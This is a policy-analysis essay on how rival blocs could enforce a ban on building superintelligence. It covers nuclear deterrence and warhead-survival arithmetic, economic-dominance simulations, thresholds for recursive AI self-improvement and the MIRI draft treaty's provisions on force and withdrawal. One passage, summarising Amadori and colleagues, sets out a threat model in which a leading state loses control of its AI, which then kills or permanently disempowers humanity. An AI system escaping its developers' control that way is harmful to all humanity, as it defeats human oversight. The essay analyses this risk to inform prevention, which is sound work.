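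Pimpale (2026) disagrees in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks the main obstacle to a disarming strike has always been its cost, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. If B can build another missile for $1 million and A needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, A loses the contest however rich it is, but A wins if AI reduces the interceptor's price to $100,000 while B's missile still costs $1 million. A could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, satellites that search for submarines with radar and lasers, and underwater drones to follow them. Pimpale says that in clear weather some lasers can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface.

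Pimpale's argument works better against missiles and silos than against dummy trucks and netting, which a country without advanced AI can make cheaply. The savings he describes also come mainly from automating engineers and office staff, who account for much of the cost of aerospace companies. Fearon thinks that turning a clever design into a working force would still take a long time, because A would have to build factories, train units and settle thousands of small disputes about how to use the new equipment. But even if both objections are right, A would only need longer. If A's lead lasts for decades and keeps growing, Pimpale's case becomes much stronger.

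What AI could eventually do therefore matters less than how fast A can act compared with how fast B can adapt. B would notice A launching thousands of satellites and could start building more submarines. It might not notice A using a new AI system to analyse data that A had been collecting for years. Winter-Levy thinks this could briefly expose a rival's forces without the rival knowing, especially if AI went from below human level to far above it within months.

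### A thousand warheads

Suppose B has 1,000 warheads, and A can destroy 90 percent of them before launch and intercept 90 percent of the rest. Each warhead then has a 1 percent chance of reaching its target. No country has ever had such capabilities, but on average ten warheads would still get through. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none arrives is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

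For a 90 percent chance that none arrives, A has to reduce each warhead's chance to a value *p* such that

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.9,

which makes *p* about 0.01 percent. A's attack and its defences together would have to be a hundred times better than in the first example.

| Chance that each warhead arrives | Average number arriving out of 1,000 | Chance that none of 1,000 arrives | Chance that none of 100 arrives |
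|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

The last column shows that small arsenals are much easier to cancel. The world had about 12,241 nuclear weapons in 2025, according to *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2025). Only the United States and Russia have more than 1,000 each. China has several hundred, and Britain and France have fewer.

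These results depend heavily on the assumption that each warhead fails independently, and many things could make them fail together. If there is a 50 percent chance that A has broken into B's command network and can stop the launch order from reaching anyone, the chance that no warhead arrives rises from 0.004 percent to just over 50 percent, even though A is no better at finding submarines or hitting missiles. If the intrusion is 90 percent likely to work, A reaches the 90 percent target without the hundredfold improvement, so one undiscovered flaw in B's network could help A more than thousands of interceptors would.

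B can reduce this danger by letting some crews fire without an order. If 200 of its warheads are on scattered trucks whose crews have that authority, and each has the usual 1 percent chance of arriving, the intrusion leaves A with a 12 percent chance of escaping unharmed. Putting all 200 on one submarine would help less, because they would survive or sink together.

A's plan could also fail all at once. Suppose its tracking system works nine times out of ten, leaving each of B's 1,000 warheads with a 0.01 percent chance of arriving. The tenth time, B's decoys fool the system, and each warhead has a 10 percent chance of arriving. The average number arriving is still about ten, but the possible outcomes are very different from those in the first example. A has an 81 percent chance of not being hit at all and a 10 percent chance of a failure in which about 100 nuclear warheads hit it. A can't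 find out whether the risk of failure is really one in ten, because it can't rehearse the attack. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

Strategists disagree about how much of B's nuclear retaliation A would have to prevent before B's deterrent weakened. Many academics hold that even a tenth of Russia's or China's warheads would devastate the United States, so destroying the other nine tenths would do little to protect it. The US government has long favoured *damage limitation*, on the grounds that losing two cities is far less bad than losing twenty. If A's leaders share the government's view, B's deterrent could weaken long before A can promise its citizens complete safety.

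B may also react dangerously to a threat that isn't real. A RAND report, quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), warned that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security". B could respond by giving junior officers the authority to launch, as in the example of the trucks, or by planning to fire as soon as its radars show an attack. Either step would make its deterrent harder to cancel and an accidental nuclear war more likely.

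### Risking nuclear war over a breach

Schelling saw that governments have options between giving in and starting a nuclear war. B could put its forces on alert, blockade A's ports or destroy one empty data centre. Each step creates some risk that events will get out of control, and B can threaten to run that risk even if it would never deliberately start a nuclear war. Fearon compares such a crisis to an auction in which each side bids the amount of risk it will accept. The side that cares more may win, even if it has fewer tanks and missiles.

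In a rough version of the auction using the earlier numbers, B loses 40 if it backs down and 100 in a nuclear war, so it should stand firm as long as it thinks the risk of war is below 40 percent. If A would lose 30 by shutting down its system, it should stand firm only up to 30 percent, and B wins. But if even imperfect defences cut A's losses in a war from 100 to 50, A can tolerate a risk of up to 60 percent, and B has to give way. An AI advantage could therefore defeat B's threats long before it enables A to neutralise B's second-strike force.

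A's leaders might also value superintelligence at much more than 30, especially if they expect it to cure diseases, make the country rich and keep them in power. B can't measure how much they value it, and both sides have reason to bluff, so the two may keep escalating until there is a war.

Past crises suggest that nuclear threats rarely force concessions. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who later wrote *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), examined 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state used a military threat to demand that another change its behaviour. States with nuclear weapons got their way about 20 percent of the time, and states without them about 32 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded that nuclear weapons are useful for self-defence but poor tools of coercion. A nuclear attack would do terrible political damage to the state that launched it and might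 destroy whatever that state wanted to gain, so opponents tend not to believe the threat.

Critics think these figures understate the influence of nuclear weapons, because nuclear states may make more ambitious demands than others. As with sanctions, the data also leave out opponents that gave in before anyone made an explicit threat. Matthew Kroenig studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. Some historians add that a few major confrontations, such as those over Berlin and Cuba, are better evidence than a count of mostly minor disputes.

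B and C have little reason to be reassured by the critics. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, a nuclear threat probably won't change A's behavior. If Kroenig is right, such threats work best for the side with the stronger nuclear force, which could well be A after several years of designing weapons with superior AI.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the best-known case of a nuclear power forcing another to undo a military move. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba after the United States blockaded the island and prepared to invade. But the United States had far more nuclear weapons and controlled the surrounding seas. President Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. B and C could also offer A something in return, but they would bargain from a weaker position than Kennedy did. Kennedy also had photographs of the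 missile sites, whereas pictures of a data centre would not show whether A was close to superintelligence. B would therefore have to rely on an estimate, and would have trouble persuading its citizens to risk their lives over it.

B might still take that risk if it expected superintelligence to end its independence. Backing down would then be almost as bad for B as war, so it would accept a higher risk of war than almost any opponent. But its government would have to be convinced of this while the danger was still a forecast. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the US nuclear monopoly of 1945–49, and Winter-Levy expects leaders to fear nuclear war more than a rival's superintelligence, because they know what a nuclear war would look like. Some draft treaties authorise force in advance, but B's leaders would still have to decide whether to use it.

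### Parties without nuclear weapons

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so most of the remaining parties could not threaten nuclear retaliation themselves. If the United States were A, many of them, such as South Korea and the Netherlands, would also depend on it for protection. A could respond to an embargo by withdrawing that protection. Even Britain, which has its own warheads and submarines, draws its missiles from a stock that the United States maintains.

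A military lead in AI would also be more useful against these countries than against nuclear powers. Fearon thinks AI could greatly improve the targeting of ordinary weapons and help an attacker hack its opponent's military computers. He cites Azerbaijan, which conquered Nagorno-Karabakh partly because it had been quick to adopt drones. He guesses that AI will usually favour the defender once both sides have it, since advancing troops have to expose themselves. But if only A can disable its opponent's communications, A's conventional forces could have a large advantage, at least for a while. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) describes a RAND report that advises the American military to use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception and resistance to cyberattack. Smaller countries could follow some of this advice, but with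 less money and weaker AI.

B could promise to protect a non-nuclear C with its own nuclear weapons, as the United States has done for its allies. That promise is less credible than a threat to retaliate for an attack on B itself. If losing C would be one fifth as bad for B as a nuclear war, B should give up C once the risk of war passes 20 percent. During the Cold War, the United States stationed hundreds of thousands of troops in Europe, partly so that a Soviet attack would kill Americans and make it harder for Washington to stay out. B could station troops in C for the same reason, but it would have to do so before the crisis.

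If C decided to build its own bomb, it would probably have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its first arsenal would be small. If C had ten warheads and A could reduce each one's chance of arriving to 1 percent, A would have a 90 percent chance of escaping unharmed. If each warhead had a 20 percent chance of arriving, C would have an 89 percent chance of landing at least one. C would therefore need to hide its few warheads much better than a large nuclear power has to, and to do so before A noticed the programme and attacked it.

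## Simulation models: when enforcement comes too late

Sanctions, chip denial and threats of force all work better against a small lead than a large one, so B and C need to know how fast A's lead could grow. Suppose A produces a quarter of the world's output. After it breaks the treaty, its economy grows by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. A starts out a third as large as all the other countries combined, and this ratio rises by a factor of 1.3/1.03 each year. A therefore equals the rest combined after

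ln(3)/ln(1.3/1.03) ≈ 4.7 years,

and is five times larger after 11.6 years. If the others grow faster, they have more time.

| Growth in the rest of the world | A equals the rest combined after | A is five times larger after |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.7 years | 11.6 years |
| 10% a year | 6.6 years | 16.2 years |
| 20% a year | 13.7 years | 33.8 years |

If the others learn to grow by 30 percent too, A stops pulling away. If they need two years to copy its methods, A levels off at about half their combined size. If they need ten, it reaches 3.4 times their combined size. A overtakes the rest of the world only if copying takes longer than 4.7 years, and researchers disagree most about whether it would take that long.

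### RAND's model of economic dominance

The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing blocs, a leader and a follower. Sometimes the leader's early advantage fades. In other cases, economic feedback widens it until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time, which Sytsma calls a *decisive economic advantage*.

The model tracks four gaps between the blocs. The technology gap compares how good their AI is, and the deployment gap compares how widely their economies use it. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centres and power needed to run AI, and the capital gap covers factories and other ordinary investment. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so zero means parity and each doubling of the ratio adds about 0.7.

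The gaps feed one another. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware. Meanwhile the follower copies technology, adopts AI itself and builds its own data centres. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, two equations describe the contest:

yearly change in *x* = *s* × *x* + *b* × *z*

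yearly change in *z* = *r* × *x* + *q* × *z*

Here *x* is the technology gap and *z* is the deployment gap. *b* measures how much the leader learns from using AI, and *r* measures how much AI use spreads as the technology improves. *q* is always negative because the follower gradually catches up in adopting AI. The most important number is *s*, the effect of the technology gap on itself. If *s* is −0.14, copying alone halves the gap every five years. If *s* is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it.

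Within the ranges Sytsma considers, the lead always widens when *s* is positive. When *s* is negative, the lead still widens if *b* × *r* is greater than *s* × *q*. In one of Sytsma's examples, *s* and *q* are both −0.2, so the follower catches up quickly on both counts, but *b* and *r* are both 0.9. Because *b* × *r* is 0.81 and *s* × *q* is only 0.04, the leader pulls away without any self-improving AI.

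A hardware shortage changes the outcome, because the leader can't use more AI than it has chips to run. The gap then widens if *b* × *v* is greater than *s* × (*w* + *v*), where *v* is the effect of extra income on hardware and *w* is the rate at which a hardware lead fades by itself. In another example, *s*, *q* and *w* are all −0.15, *b* is 0.2, *r* is 0.4 and *v* is 0.05. With plentiful hardware the leader would pull away, since 0.08 is more than 0.0225. With a shortage its lead slowly shrinks, since 0.010 is less than 0.015. But if the leader put twice as much of its extra income into hardware, raising *v* to 0.1, its lead would widen. A chip shortage therefore holds the leader back only while it can't put enough of its extra income into hardware.

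Slow capital markets delay the widening, but they don't stop it if the technology and deployment gaps are already feeding each other.

### Four thousand random runs

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing them at random from wide ranges. A few of the ranges are based partly on history. The range for *q*, for example, draws on the spread of smartphones, which took about four years to go from 10 to 50 percent of users. There is no precedent for *b* and *r*, so Sytsma lets them fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The leader's head start lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months.

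The gap closed in about 21 percent of the runs. In another 28 percent it was widening, but so slowly that the leader was on average only 30 percent richer after 20 years. In the remaining 51 percent the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If a leader that rich spent a tenth of its output on hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower produced in ten. The share of runs in which the leader became 100 times richer rose from 42 percent with a three-month head start to 60 percent with a two-year one.

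Of the 2,024 runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive *s*. Those 1,942 took about ten years on average to reach that gap. Most of the other 82 depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware, and they took longer.

### Denial that starts at a fivefold lead

Sytsma then took the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap, went back to the moment when the leader's income first reached five times the follower's, and let the follower respond. One policy, *full-stack denial*, combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and infrastructure. Another, *ecosystem containment*, is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries through technical standards, government purchasing rules and restricted access to platforms. Each policy comes in three strengths and stays in force until year 20. The table shows how often each policy prevented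 a hundredfold gap, and the average delay when it failed.

| Policy | Prevented, self-reinforcing AI progress | Delay | Prevented, no self-reinforcing progress | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 0.0 years | 9.6% | 0.4 years |
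| Medium containment | 0.6% | 0.0 years | 14.5% | 0.8 years |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

Containment does so little because it leaves the leader's laboratories and chip supply alone. Even denial would look worse to B and C than it does here, since a run counts as a success even if the leader ends up 90 times richer. Medium denial kept the final gap below fiftyfold in 60 percent of runs without self-reinforcing progress, but even strong denial did so in only 8 percent of runs with it.

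Strong denial was more effective when it began at a much smaller gap, preventing about 25 percent of the hundredfold gaps that self-reinforcing progress would otherwise have produced, but this share fell quickly the later denial began. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response may matter more than its strength, and that a follower who waits for proof may act too late.

### What these figures depend on

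The shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range chosen for *s*. Sytsma draws *s* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive, meaning that progress is self-reinforcing, in about 62.5 percent of runs. A hundredfold gap followed in roughly 78 percent of those runs and 5 percent of the others. Someone who thought self-reinforcing progress had only a 10 percent chance would therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 13 percent of the time, rather than 51 percent.

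The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma takes it from work by Eth and Davidson, who estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster. If software progress becomes four times faster, half of it matters, and rivals fail to copy a quarter of the gain, the leader's technology pulls ahead by about 65 percent a year, or 0.5 in logarithms. But the model multiplies this rate by the existing gap. The two calculations agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that ratio, the model makes the lead grow faster than the estimate justifies.

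Late denial also fails partly because Sytsma assumes that it barely slows AI research. Strong denial lowers *s* by only 0.06. To see how much this matters, ignore every other feedback and set *s* at 0.25, the middle of the positive range. Going from a fivefold to a hundredfold gap multiplies its logarithm by 2.86, which takes

ln(2.86)/0.25 = 4.2 years.

With *s* at 0.19 it takes 5.5 years, a delay of 1.3 years, which is the same as Sytsma's average for strong denial. If denial began when the leader was only 1.5 times ahead, the delay would be 3.1 years. To stop the lead from widening at all, denial would have to lower *s* by 0.25.

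A real embargo might do more than the denial in Sytsma's model. In the earlier chip calculations, an embargo more than doubled the time A needed for a given increase in effective compute, whereas strong denial in the model adds only about a third. But the model also assumes that the follower can impose the same denial at any point, without any loss to itself. By the time a follower has only a fifth of the leader's income, it would probably have lost some of its control over the supply chain.

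The more hopeful figures, for runs without self-reinforcing progress, come from only about 80 runs. Strong denial failed in about six of them, so a few different draws would have changed the result noticeably. The figures also cover only runs that were already heading for a hundredfold gap, and most runs with a negative *s* never got near one.

Two other simplifications favour the leader. In the model, the follower doesn't copy faster as the gap grows, although a country that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that faster copying could turn a gap that grows forever into one that is very large but finite. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, that it works reliably and that its owner never loses control of it.

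Finally, the model leaves out alliances and military force. Sytsma says economic dominance does not mean the leader can coerce others. A follower with one hundredth of the leader's income might still have submarines that could destroy the leader's cities. The simulations are therefore evidence about when A becomes immune to economic pressure and chip denial, but not about whether threats of force would still work.

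### Outgrowing everyone else combined

Sytsma treats the follower as a single bloc, but a treaty's remaining parties may trade with A, with one another or with both. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether one country could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone. Most economists reject its starting assumption that growth will keep accelerating once machines can do all human work. An economy could then use its output to build more machine workers, which would produce more output, so larger economies would grow faster.

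In Forethought's formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and output after *t* years is

*Y*/(1 − *k* × *Y* × *t*),

where *Y* is its starting size and *k* is the same for everyone. Suppose A has 60 percent of world output and grows at 6 percent, while the others trade as one bloc with 40 percent and grow at 4 percent. A starts out 1.5 times as large as the others. After ten years it is only 2.25 times as large, but after 15 years it is six times as large, and after 16 years 13.5 times. The formula reaches infinity before the end of the seventeenth year, so it can't hold for long. But it illustrates how a lead can look manageable for a decade and then become overwhelming over the next six years.

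The same formula makes it hard for a country with less than half of world output to win alone. If A has 25 percent and refuses to trade, the countries with the other 75 percent can form a larger bloc and outgrow it. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could still get past half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, so if the United States were A, its allies' choice of side could decide which bloc outgrew the other.

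Those allies have reason to hesitate. If countries with 51 percent of world output leave the rest behind, some of them could later do the same to their partners. Forethought replies that a shared ideology or binding promises might hold the group together, and that a single country large enough to win alone wouldn't face the problem.

Dependence on foreign suppliers would not necessarily stop A either. Forethought considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A would keep its share of the total, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. A could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually and avoid the drop in output.

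Forethought is most convinced by the objection that other countries would copy A. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology invented elsewhere. Rivals can train their models on a leading model's output, or buy a robot and take it apart. To prevent this, A's government would have to stop its companies from selling many of their best products abroad. Those companies would have strong reasons to resist, since most of the world's workers and factories are in other countries. For instance, an American AI might direct workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then be on German soil. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

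B and C might do part of that work for A by imposing a general embargo. If they refuse to buy A's machines and AI services, they also lose the chance to learn from them. This is another reason to withhold a few inputs that A can't replace while still buying and studying what A sells.

Rivals might also copy the leader too late to catch up. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought points out that a country with a temporary lead could claim most of the energy and materials in the solar system, and so stay ahead even after its rivals had learned everything it knew.

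### Whether rivals can keep copying

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives much less weight to copying. Amadori and colleagues describe a world in which no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development. B and C would be in that situation if their treaty collapsed. The paper argues that access to the best AI would then decide almost everything else. Once AI does most AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage "can only grow" until nobody can resist it.

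They expect one of three outcomes: one superpower permanently dominates the world, a trailing superpower attacks before it is too late and starts a devastating war, or the leader loses control of its AI, which then kills or permanently disempowers humanity. They think other countries have little chance of preventing these outcomes. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by cutting off supplies, but it would probably develop its own supply chain within a few years. Nuclear threats would be unreliable because the red line would be vague and the only penalty would be all-out war.

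*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) identifies three positions among experts. One of them, the "dominance doctrine", holds that the first state with sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming superiority. In Sytsma's terms, this requires a positive *s*, which automating research does not guarantee. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, A's rivals can catch up by copying discoveries that were hard to make, even if A has the best automated researchers in the world.

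So far, rivals have kept up quite well. Späth compares the race to a rubber band, because open models, which anyone can download, have repeatedly come close to the frontier within months. Similarly, Epoch AI estimates that China has lagged by seven months on average. If the rest of the world in the growth example started growing by 30 percent seven months after A, A's share of world output would rise only from 25 to 28 percent. The real lag would be longer, because a country can copy a model much faster than it can reorganise its economy around it. But even a lag several times longer could still leave A's economy smaller than the rest of the world's.

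Foreign countries may also receive much of the money. Davidson notes that the producers of widely useful technologies often keep only a small part of the benefits, and that competition between AI companies may drive down their prices. Most of the workers, machines and materials that AI needs to be useful are outside the United States, so most of the added output may be too.

However, this evidence comes from a period in which companies sell access to their best models, publish some of their methods and lose staff to competitors. A could end all three. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would largely stop once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets and a rival couldn't plant a spy among the researchers. A laboratory with no human researchers would give a rival fewer openings than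 Los Alamos gave Soviet spies. On the commenter's view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it started months or years early and nobody attacked or strictly embargoed it.

Secrecy would help A most if its AI kept improving throughout the years it needed to build factories and power plants. If progress slowed before they were finished, rivals could reach the same level of AI while A was still building. So B and C can't rely on today's short lags continuing, though A's research lead may also end before it becomes an economic one.

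### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (15 September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues work out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without adding human researchers or computing power. They focus on two loops. In the first, better algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find further improvements.

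Progress accelerates if the combined strength of these loops is more than 1. Suppose that making algorithms 1 percent better directly raises the yearly amount of improvement by 0.4 percent. Suppose it also makes AI 0.8 percent more capable, and each percent of capability adds 0.5 percent to research output. Their combined strength is then 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so algorithms still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. If each percent of capability added 1 percent to research output instead, the combined strength would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate.

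Cunningham and colleagues then estimate where AI research stands, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They find that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They call this a rough calculation and find evidence that the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out AI research crossing the threshold soon.

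Several things could keep it from being crossed. AI may help with only some parts of research, leaving the rest to scarce human experts. Laboratories may run short of data or of computing power for experiments. Past gains in algorithms also came alongside huge growth in computing power, and that growth may be hard to continue. If experiments turn out to be the main limit, chip denial would both shrink the leader's stock of machines and weaken the loop that makes the lead grow. Sytsma's strong denial mostly lacks this second effect.

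Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might become much better at the tasks that improve AI without becoming equally good at running factories or designing weapons. A's research lead could then grow rapidly well before its economy or army did, which would give B and C some time to respond with the means they still had.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar threshold in a different way. He compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how much harder research becomes as AI advances. Suppose one step forward could make research 10 percent more productive, but only 60 percent of that gain survives testing, review and training of the next model, leaving 6 percent. If research also becomes 5 percent harder with each step, the ratio is 1.2. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. If slow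 human review let only 40 percent of the gain through, the ratio would be 0.8, and successive improvements would shrink and die out.

In Burtsev's model, the ratio can eventually fall back below 1 if research keeps getting harder. A burst of self-improvement would then end, at least until someone found a new approach, and A's rivals would have a chance to catch up.

He also shows that several countries can cross the threshold together when none would do so alone. Suppose A and B each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Together they reach 1.1. If B stopped sharing its research, both would fall back to 0.7. Cutting scientific ties could therefore slow A if A still depended on foreign ideas, but it would do little to slow a leader whose ratio from its own work was already above 1.

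### Seeing the point coming

If B and C wait for the gap to show up in income statistics, they will probably be too late. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if AI keeps improving with scale, as many leaders of AI laboratories expect. In the growth example, A's economy needs 4.7 years of extraordinary growth to equal the rest of the world's. A could therefore have superintelligence while its income lead was still far below the fivefold level at which Sytsma's denial begins.

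Test scores give earlier warning, but they can mislead. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They still don't think AI research has reached self-sustaining acceleration. More money and chips can produce rapid progress without it. Burtsev also finds that a system can cross the threshold before anyone sees it speed up. If his ratio is 1.05 and each new generation of AI takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement grows by at most about 10 percent a year, which would be easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations.

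B and C would do better to measure the feedback itself. Sytsma suggests watching how fast AI use is spreading, how much the leader invests in hardware and how much its AI improves through use. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Treaty inspectors could demand the same figures, though a government preparing to leave the treaty would have a strong incentive to falsify them. Burtsev adds that the estimates have to cover successive generations of AI. If each generation takes six months, inspectors may need a year of data to see a change, while A keeps moving ahead.

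Better measurement also creates a danger. Amadori and colleagues expect a trailing power to attack if the leader's progress is visible or predictable enough to show that time is running out. A therefore has a reason to hide its progress, but if it does, B and C may fear that it is further ahead than they can see.

B and C would also have to decide how certain they need to be. Suppose inspectors estimate each year how much one point on the capabilities index adds to research productivity, with a standard error of four percentage points, and raise the alarm at 15 percent, the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Each year, they would have a 7 percent chance of raising a false alarm if the true figure is still 9, and a 31 percent chance of missing the warning if it has reached 17. Lowering the alarm to 12 reduces the missed warnings to 11 percent but raises the false alarms to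 23 percent. If the true figure stays at 9 for five years, the lower threshold raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 29 to 72 percent. B and C could reasonably send more inspectors after a reading of 12, but they could hardly start a war over a reading that would probably occur sooner or later even if A complied.

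## Draft treaties: penalties and safeguards arranged in advance

B and C could act on a warning more easily if all three blocs had agreed on the response while A still needed the treaty. Several researchers have drafted agreements that try to settle the response in advance. The drafts show what people who want a ban expect states to accept, and which powers they think the enforcers would need. No government has adopted one, so they are not evidence of what works.

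### The MIRI draft

The most detailed draft treaty is in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a halt with the United States and China as the first members of the treaty's Executive Council. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, a limit that several existing models already exceed. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. It would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, so A could not pull ahead lawfully as it did in the opening case. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

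Under Article XI, a party that receives a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend force.

Article XII, "Protective Actions", covers the use of force. Any party may use force on credible evidence that a state is building superintelligence or is about to, whether or not that state belongs to the treaty. These actions range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must announce its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or use the action to change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.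 The Executive Council reviews each action. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, the Council also reports to a conference of all the parties.

Similar treaties usually leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues state them explicitly because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and hope that clear limits will prevent abuse. MIRI's *Summary* presents force as a fallback in an agreement meant to prevent military conflict.

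Article XV of the MIRI draft lets a party leave on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The wording closely follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An NPT member gives three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, explains its reasons, and can then leave and keep everything it built as a member. But under the MIRI draft, a departing state must spend its notice period handing over or permanently disabling its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Other parties can still use force against it after it has left. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties.

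### Who would make a leader dismantle its chips?

A state that leaves the treaty to build superintelligence will not destroy the machines it needs, so Article XV is more useful as a warning to the other parties. In the opening case, A broke no rule by leaving. Under the MIRI draft, A would be in breach as soon as it refused to start dismantling, and leaving would not normally cancel a duty that was already due. B and C would therefore have clear grounds to act months before A's withdrawal took effect.

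Those months may still not be enough. A million H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would reach the draft's training limit in about 40 minutes, and could do a thousand times that much computing in a month. Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence needs, but A's breakout time would be far shorter with its chips in place than without them. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they want people to keep using existing AI. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states scrapped their chips and chip factories, but they rely instead on strong inspection and the political will to enforce the treaty.

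The inspection system would let B and C know where most of A's data centres were, because the draft gathers chips into declared sites. But A could try to move its chips after giving notice, or build its sites from the beginning to withstand attack. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines, which would keep A's data centres within reach of an attack.

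Some state still has to carry out the threat. If a smaller country broke the treaty, the United States and China could probably stop it together, and the draft seems written mainly for this case. Its non-proliferation measures focus on countries outside the agreement, and its precedents for force include Iraq and Iran, which were much weaker than the states that attacked them. If A is the United States or China, enforcement depends mostly on the other.

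A could also block challenge inspections on its own territory, because these short-notice visits to suspicious sites need a consensus of the Executive Council. The draft partly makes up for this by giving American and Chinese intelligence all the data the inspectors collect. It also lets a party use force without the council's prior approval.

The Security Council offers even less, because A could veto enforcement if it were the United States or China. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. An appeal to the Council against A would therefore put the accusation on record and use up time. The drafters were right not to make the use of force depend on such an appeal succeeding.

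The draft treaties' promise of no retaliation is much less realistic. As a party, A agrees not to punish a legitimate attack on its own data centres, but this no longer binds it once it leaves the treaty. Few nuclear powers would keep such a promise while missiles were heading towards them.

### Does self-defence cover AI research?

The MIRI draft bases the use of force on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this right to imminent attacks. Their usual test, from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837, requires a danger so immediate that there is no time for any other response. Far fewer lawyers accept force against a danger that may appear years later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously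 condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

A training run fits this test poorly. It may last for months, leaving time for other measures, and A may have no plan to attack anyone. If the main danger is that A loses control of its system, no hostile intention is involved. Scher and colleagues reply that threats from superintelligence could develop so fast that states have to act first. That argument is most persuasive just before the system is finished, but B and C may not be able to tell when that is. They would have the best chance of stopping A much earlier, when their legal case is weakest.

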